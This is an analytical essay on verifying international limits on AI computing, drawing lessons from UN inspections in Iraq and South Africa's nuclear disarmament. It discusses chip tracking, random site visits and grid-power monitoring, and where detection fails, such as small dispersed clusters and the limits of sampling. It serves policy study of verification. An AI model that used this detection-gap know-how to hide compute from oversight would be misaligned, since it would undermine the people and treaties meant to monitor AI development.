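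By February 2003 Iraqi officials had more or less given up. When Blix and ElBaradei urged them over dinner in Baghdad to be more forthcoming, one told Blix that the war would happen whatever any of them did. Given what Bush had told Blair in January, the official was probably right. Yet Iraq had let inspectors back in a few months earlier, although it had good reason to expect no reward. Pauly admits that his theory fails to explain this. Iraq may have agreed partly because it had almost no weapons left to give up.

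### How South Africa convinced the inspectors

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and begun a seventh when its government decided in 1989 to stop. It dismantled them in secret, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that October. It did not mention the weapons, and the treaty did not require it to report weapons it no longer had. Inspectors grew suspicious because it had a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. The head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation later said that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

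On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before. Like Iraq, South Africa had disarmed without witnesses, kept quiet about it and destroyed papers. But it had kept the records of how much weapons-grade uranium it made and where that uranium went, and it now gave inspectors access to them. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the agency used the records.

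| What inspectors wanted to know | How they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was any uranium-235 missing? | They compared what had gone into the pilot enrichment plant with what was in its products and waste. | An apparent discrepancy in 1992, which shrank to a level that normal uncertainties could explain |
| Could the plant have made more weapons-grade uranium than South Africa declared? | They went through thousands of operating records, including those for shutdowns, and reports on chemical losses. | Its capacity matched the declaration |
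| Had all the uranium in the weapons come back? | They audited transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons. | All of it was under IAEA safeguards |
| Did the surviving weapon parts match the records? | They compared identification numbers with the logs kept during construction and the lists made during dismantling. | They matched |

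The first check works because enrichment sorts uranium atoms but does not create or destroy them. If the plant had made material for an extra bomb, the uranium-235 in it should have been missing from the declared total.

Inspectors visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. In July 1993 they watched workers fill two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. The government also gave the agency a standing invitation to return to any place connected with the programme.

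South Africa's accounts still had gaps. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, or how workers had dismantled the first device's non-nuclear parts. The figures for a second enrichment plant, which made uranium unsuitable for weapons, did not yet balance, and work on them continued (Heinonen 2014, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). The IAEA nevertheless wrote that it had "no indication" that any sensitive parts remained usable. In August 1994 it confirmed that South Africa had dismantled all seven devices, according to South African History Online.

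The inspectors could accept these gaps because they had accounted for the one ingredient every bomb needed. South Africa's motives also made the gaps easier to accept. It had given up its weapons by choice, and no foreign government was massing an army on its border or demanding that its president leave. When its figures didn't balance, its engineers helped find out why, and inspectors could treat the discrepancy as a problem in the records.

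The White House held South Africa up as an example to Iraq in January 2003, but the comparison was fair only for nuclear weapons. By 1998, the IAEA had resolved its main questions about nuclear disarmament in Iraq too. South Africa also had chemical and biological programmes, and no international body ever verified that it had ended them. If the Security Council had demanded proof of what happened to every litre of agent, South Africa might have found it as hard to provide as Iraq did.

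## Could clean findings about hidden AI computing be dismissed in the same way?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement requires governments to declare their AI chips and data centres, and no inspectorate looks for undeclared ones. So nobody has yet searched a country for hidden AI computing and found none. If inspectors did search and found nothing, a suspicious government could dismiss their finding much as Washington dismissed Blix's and ElBaradei's. Dismissing it would be harder to justify if the government suspected a very large data centre than if it suspected a few thousand chips.

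### What exists so far

The closest thing to an international arrangement is a planned channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI-related incidents. The two governments agreed to set it up, and to hold talks on AI, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Such a channel depends on governments reporting their own incidents, so it cannot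 reveal a facility that one of them is hiding.

Six American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). These auditors will examine companies that have agreed to let them in, and will not look for undeclared facilities.

The technology for checking an agreement is also unfinished. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, write that the possible methods "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites. Inspectors and satellites were also the main methods of checking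 Iraq.

### What inspectors would do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. It divides the work into watching declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The table counts how many proposals include each measure. The Iraqi equivalents are an inference and do not come from the paper.

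| Measure | Proposals, out of eight | Nearest equivalent in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | 7 | Visits to factories known from the 1990s |
| Challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a breach | 6 | Unannounced visits to undeclared sites |
| A register of where chips are | 7 | Seals on uranium and tags on machine tools |
| Tracking chips from the factory | 6 | Tracing Iraq's purchases abroad |
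| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Satellite surveillance |
| Monitoring of electricity use | 5 | The oversized power supply that inspectors noticed at Tarmiya in 1991 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Asylum for defectors |
| Intelligence sources and interviews | 4 | Interviews with scientists |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared facilities than on finding undeclared ones. If inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they write, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

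The proposals also disagree about what would count as a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed, a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the training of AI models and check the limits mainly by tracking chips. The draft would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing power. It would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is how people measure a run's size, while other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27. A search good enough to check a limit of 10^27 could be nearly useless for checking one of 10^24.

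It also matters who does the inspecting. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 arms-control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among several states, they did so in 53 per cent of cases, and a treaty organisation or another outside body did the rest. If the United States and China followed the usual pattern, each would send its own people to inspect the other. A government might then believe a clean result more readily, as the American government believed the Iraq Survey Group after doubting Blix. But the host would have more reason to fear spying, as Iraq had with UNSCOM because of its links with American intelligence.

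An international inspectorate would have trouble recruiting. Inspectors at the IAEA and at the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Uppsala University (2026), while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. If they fell behind, sceptics would have a good reason to discount their findings.

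### A million chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

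Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of all the chips, although it looked just for large data centres.

The million chips are unaccounted for in the same sense as Iraq's growth media were. Most of them may be in ordinary companies that have never published their purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten use the figure properly, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In the Iraq case, officials treated similar upper limits as actual stockpiles, and a politician could easily do the same with "a million missing chips".

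Better chip records would help, but probably not enough to rule out a small hidden programme. One covert training run that researchers have studied in detail would need about 2,100 H100s, or roughly one in every 10,000 of the world's AI chips. UNMOVIC could not rule out extra anthrax because producing it would have taken only a third of one per cent of the growth media Iraq had imported. Ruling out the covert run from records alone would require accounts about thirty times as accurate as those needed to rule out the anthrax. Governments that had to declare their chips would provide better records than Epoch AI can assemble from outside, but those records would also have to track chips that break, change hands or are scrapped.

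Inspectors could say more about large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Hidden sites of 10,000 and even 100,000 "cannot be ruled out", although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research suggests.

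### What a random search could claim

Inspectors who don't know where to look can choose places at random. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how many visits this would take in the United States if somebody divided a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations among small sites of 16 chips each. The run would need 131 sites to finish within two years. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 business premises use enough electricity that such a site would not stand out. Inspectors would need 2,649 random visits a year, or about 5,300 over the two years, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site.

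That is a surprisingly small number, since 5,300 visits would cover little more than 2 per cent of the premises. But inspectors need to find only one site to expose the run. On average, visiting 2.25 per cent of the premises would turn up about three of the 131 sites, and the chance of missing every one is

**(1 − 0.0225)^131 ≈ 0.05**

The workload is realistic. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. In Iraq, about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors made 731 inspections in less than four months, a rate of some 2,400 a year.

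Blix's inspectors mostly returned to sites they knew from the 1990s, so nobody could calculate the chance that they would find weapons kept elsewhere. Inspectors can calculate that chance when they choose sites at random from a complete list.

Parshall's calculation still depends on two assumptions: that every visit to the right building succeeds, and that the electricity data have correctly excluded all the other buildings. The table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong. The last column and the bottom row follow from his figures, but he does not give them.

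| Assumption | Visits a year needed for a 95% chance | Chance of a find with only 2,649 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 2,649 | 95% |
| Half the visits to the right building fail | 5,297 | 77% |
| Inspectors have only the crudest electricity screen he tested | About 5,000 | 79% |
| Both problems at once | About 10,000 | 55% |

He also assumes that inspectors know how big the hidden sites are. If they don't, they need 6,748 visits a year even when everything else goes well.

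Parshall writes that "nothing in this paper measures" the chance that a visit succeeds, and that number was also missing in Iraq. He also points out that a site hidden well enough to fool one inspection would probably fool the next, so repeat visits add less than the arithmetic suggests.

Parshall also assumes that the electricity data can be trusted, and this assumption matters even more for a treaty. He makes it because he is mainly concerned with a government looking for private rule-breakers in its own country. Between rival states, the suspected government would control the grid and the meters, so inspectors would have to treat its data as a declaration to check, or install their own instruments. Parshall's calculation also leaves out sites that generate their own power, and nobody has published a comparable list of premises for China.

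As in Iraq, the most alarming claims are the easiest to test. A run ten times as large as the one in Parshall's main example, spread over sites of the same size, would need 1,313 sites, and inspectors could find one with 267 visits a year. A run one tenth the size of Parshall's would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take 24,112 visits a year. The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is one hundredth the size of Parshall's run. Random visits could hardly check compliance with that limit, which is one reason the draft relies on tracking chips.

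So an honest clean finding would be narrow. Inspectors could say that if somebody had spent the past two years on a hidden run of 10^26 operations, using small sites on the public grid, they would probably have found part of it. A person who had put the chance of such a run at 50 per cent should then lower it to about 5 per cent if inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run, but only to 31 per cent if they had a 55 per cent chance. Neither figure would show that the country had no undeclared chips.

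### Comparing AI with Iraq

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the history of arms control, mainly from nuclear test bans and biological weapons. The table's comparisons with Iraq are inferences from the two records.

| | Iraq in 2002–2003 | AI computing | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the accounts | Growth media, shells, precursors | Perhaps a million chips | Inference |
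| Equipment with innocent uses | Fermenters, aluminium tubes | Data centres that serve companies, scientists and armies | Daley compares AI with biotechnology; the step to Iraq is an inference |
| Fear of another underestimate | The surprises of 1991 and 1995 | No such surprise yet under an agreement | Inference |
| Informants | Curveball and other exiles | Whistleblowers and interviews | Inference |
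| Stakes | Nuclear and biological weapons | A lasting lead in AI | Daley compares AI with nuclear arms control; the step to Iraq is an inference |
| Physical traces | Many from a uranium plant, few from a store of anthrax | Many from a large data centre, few from a small one | Inference |
| Supply | Many goods that ordinary industry also used | A handful of companies that nobody can do without | Inference, from facts in Koopmanschap and Barten |
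| Ageing | Mustard gas stayed potent for years | Newer chips and methods overtake old ones | Inference, from facts in Parshall |
| Record of cheating | Long and proven | None | Inference |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale AI computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much space and equipment. Daley agrees that AI data centres are easy to see, but adds that they can do both permitted and forbidden work. He therefore places them between missile silos, which inspectors can tell from other buildings, and fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A search for a huge undeclared data centre would resemble ElBaradei's search for a uranium plant, and a clean result would deserve a good deal of trust. A search for a few racks of chips would be more like Blix's search for anthrax, and a clean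 result would deserve less trust.

The most useful difference from Iraq is that advanced chips come from very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. Monitors could count new chips as they left the factory, and no hidden factory could make chips of this quality today. If the counting worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Those chips would wear out and become outdated, so the problem would shrink each year. In Iraq, the list of unaccounted-for items stayed long no matter how many inspections UNMOVIC made.

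The ageing of hardware offers limited reassurance, because hidden chips, unlike old sarin, which decayed, could become more capable over time. Parshall chose two years because a hidden run that took longer would fall behind a later one on better chips with better methods. At today's pace of progress, that point comes after about four and a half months. But he also assumes that under a treaty, training methods would keep becoming about 50 per cent more efficient each year. After two years, the same hidden chips could then do the work of 2.25 times as many, even though they would have lost ground to newer chips.

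No agreement on AI computing exists yet, so no state has a record of breaking one. A government would therefore have less reason to start out nearly certain of cheating than Washington had with Iraq. But inspectors would also have no past successes to cite. Discovering the first hidden data centre could affect analysts as discovering Iraq's calutrons did in 1991, making them distrust clean findings for years, including findings about other countries.

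Informants could cause trouble much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that rewards could encourage people to report hidden data centres. Rewards would attract truthful witnesses, but also fabricators like Curveball. An engineer who had worked in a legitimate data centre could invent a convincing account of a secret one.

A determined sceptic could also always suggest another place where a facility might be. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that putting one under the sea is a comparatively unlikely way to cheat, but that the risk is not zero. This reasonable conclusion gives the possibility a small weight. The American agencies gave an unlikely deception far too much weight in the case of Curveball's wall. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban did something similar with a real but uncertain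 method of muffling explosions. They assumed that it would work as well as it possibly could, and argued that any remaining risk was too much.

### Settling the numbers before the search

Governments could agree on detection probabilities before inspections begin, whereas in 2003 each side could choose its own figure after seeing the results. Suppose the Security Council had accepted in November 2002 that a few months of inspections would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a revived nuclear programme and a 2 per cent chance of finding some old shells. Cheney could still have said in March that ElBaradei was wrong, but reporters could have asked him which part of the estimate he rejected. Daley proposes something similar for AI, in which experts would test the methods against cheating scenarios that both sides had approved in advance and publish how uncertain the results were.

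An agreed figure would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not scientific results. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. No figure would have persuaded an official who was absolutely certain about Iraq, either.

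The best way to get these figures is to hide things and see whether inspectors find them. Organisers could install harmless clusters of chips in ordinary buildings, tell the inspectors only that some existed, and count how many they found. Nobody ran such a test for Iraq, and governments based their arguments about the inspectors' abilities almost entirely on the history of the 1990s.

Such trials would have to be fairly large. If inspectors found 16 of 20 planted clusters, their estimated success rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Even if they found all 20, the true rate could still be as low as 86 per cent.

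Parshall has run a version of this test. He added the recorded power use of real AI jobs to recordings from working electricity networks and checked how often a detector noticed. In some settings it found the job every hour, while in others it did hardly better than chance. In theory, a standard statistical threshold should have given one false alarm in 1,000 hours, but on one campus it gave false alarms in 37 to 110 hours out of 120, depending on the version. Parshall calculates that even one false alarm a day on each of America's 200,000 local power lines would produce six million a month. With that many alarms, analysts could find a suspicious pattern anywhere, as they did when they had more satellite pictures of Iraqi lorries.

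Real offenders, like planted targets, can be used to test how well a detection method works. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at sites where the lighting alone used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. Parshall estimates that the utility caught perhaps a tenth of them each year before it installed smart meters. The utility said it later cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, though an opposition politician disputed this. No government was protecting these growers, so the result applies only partly to a facility that a government protects.

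The main limit of planted targets is that people who hide a cluster for a test may not try as hard as a state with years to prepare, so a sceptic can always say that the real enemy is cleverer. Publishing every detail of the tests would also teach cheaters what works. Daley suggests letting a panel that both sides trust keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions. He points to a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used their work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

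### Putting the accusers to the test

Random visits work badly when there is only one hidden site. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single cluster among 235,000 premises, inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of them. If a good tip narrowed the choice to 100 buildings, they would need to visit only 95. Intelligence agencies therefore have to share what they know if they want inspections to succeed.

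In Iraq, inspectors had time to check only half of Britain's leads, and they reached Curveball's warehouse only after Powell had used Curveball's story at the Security Council. Sharing tips earlier would have tested the accusers' claims as well as Iraq's. If inspectors had gone to the warehouse in December with Curveball's description of the building, they could have compared that description with the solid wall there before the CIA settled its internal dispute about him.

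It would not have made the agencies accept the answer, since they already had satellite pictures of the wall and explained them away. Agencies also have good reasons to protect their sources, and a host that sees inspectors arriving with foreign intelligence will suspect that information flows both ways. Daley describes how this can become a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes the host restrict access, which leaves more doubt and makes the other side demand even more intrusive access. He recommends designing inspections so that inspectors learn whether the host is complying and as little else as possible, and so that the host can verify this. He concedes that nobody knows whether such inspections can work against the intelligence services of a large state.

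A rule could also require agencies to reconsider after each clean report. Within a month, say, they would have to write down how likely they had thought it was that the hidden facility existed, how likely they had thought inspectors were to find it, and how likely they now thought it was to exist. This would address the failure the Iraq Inquiry criticised in Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. It would also give analysts an excuse to change their minds, since everyone would have to produce a new judgement.

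The new assessment could become a formality. In January 2003 the American agencies issued another estimate, which repeated their old figure for Iraq's chemical weapons. Requiring them to state the chance of detection would at least have exposed their reasoning for keeping it. But no rule for analysts could have changed the policy of removing Saddam Hussein, because that policy did not depend on what they wrote.

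### Deciding when a case is closed

In 1999 the Security Council put off deciding exactly what Iraq had to do to have sanctions suspended, so Iraq could not tell how much disclosure would be enough. A treaty on AI computing could set the conditions for ending an investigation in advance. For example, inspectors might have to trace 99 per cent of the chips a country had bought, visit every building named in a credible tip, and complete two years of random visits without finding hidden computing.

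An innocent country must be able to pass the test. If governments had to prove what happened to every chip, any careless government would fail. The IAEA closed South Africa's case despite gaps in the records because the figures for weapons-grade uranium balanced. For AI, inspectors could use counts of chips leaving the factory in a similar way, but only for chips made after the counting began.

A stated test for clean findings would make it harder for a government to keep adding demands, but a cheater would also know exactly which requirements to meet. New evidence must therefore be able to reopen a case, and a government acting in bad faith could claim to have such evidence.

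The IAEA offers a model for wording clean findings about hidden AI computing. After the 1991 discoveries in Iraq, its member states drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement approved in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Some of these agreements also require states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones, and let inspectors visit them (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). If a country has both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. For a country without the protocol, it reports only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

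The distinction would have helped in November 1990, when the IAEA's statement about Iraq's declared material was correct but did not cover the rest of the country. An AI inspectorate could likewise report separately on declared data centres and on the search for undeclared ones, so that nobody mistook one for the other. The IAEA also reconsiders the broader conclusion every year, which would suit AI well because a clean finding would lose value as new methods allowed smaller clusters to do more.

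The broader conclusion does not include a detection probability, so a reader still cannot tell how strong "no sign" is. The agency also needs years of cooperation to reach it, so the countries that most need a trusted clean finding are usually the least able to get one. The agency has never drawn the conclusion for Iran, and Iraq could not have qualified in 2003 because it had no protocol in force.

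### The danger of believing too easily

Any remedy for doubting inspectors too much could be misused to make people trust them too much. Cheney's warning about "false comfort" describes a real risk. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is running a hidden training programme, and believes that inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A clean report should then lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. But if the inspectors' real chance of finding the programme was 55 per cent, the estimate should be about 16 per cent. The government would be underestimating the danger, and might cut back its own intelligence work as a result.

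A cheater would also notice how good the inspectors really were. Parshall cites a standard result from the theory of inspections. If cheating brings a gain when it succeeds and a penalty when it fails, it is worth trying whenever the chance of being caught is below

**gain / (gain + penalty)**

Cheating with a 95 per cent chance of being caught is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty, but that threshold falls to about 1.2 times if the chance is 55 per cent. Some governments may expect an enormous gain from a lasting lead in AI, so an inspectorate good enough for most purposes could still fail to deter them.

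Late discovery is also a problem. Iraq could not have threatened anyone with an enrichment plant until it had enriched enough uranium for a bomb, and inspectors who found the plant before then could have shut it down. But once a forbidden AI model exists, its makers can copy it. Daley points out that inspectors who detect the training run only after the model exists have provided "information, not a warning". Parshall's 95 per cent is the chance of finding at least one site during the two years, and some of those finds would come in the last few months.

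These are good reasons to measure the chance of detection carefully, give it as a range and keep looking after a clean result, but they do not justify ignoring the result. A government that expects inspectors to miss a small cluster can say so beforehand. After a clean result, it can leave its estimate for small clusters almost unchanged and still accept that a huge data centre has become much less likely. If no clean finding would lower its suspicion, an innocent rival gains nothing by admitting inspectors. Saddam Hussein reached much the same conclusion in 1998, when he chose sanctions without inspectors.
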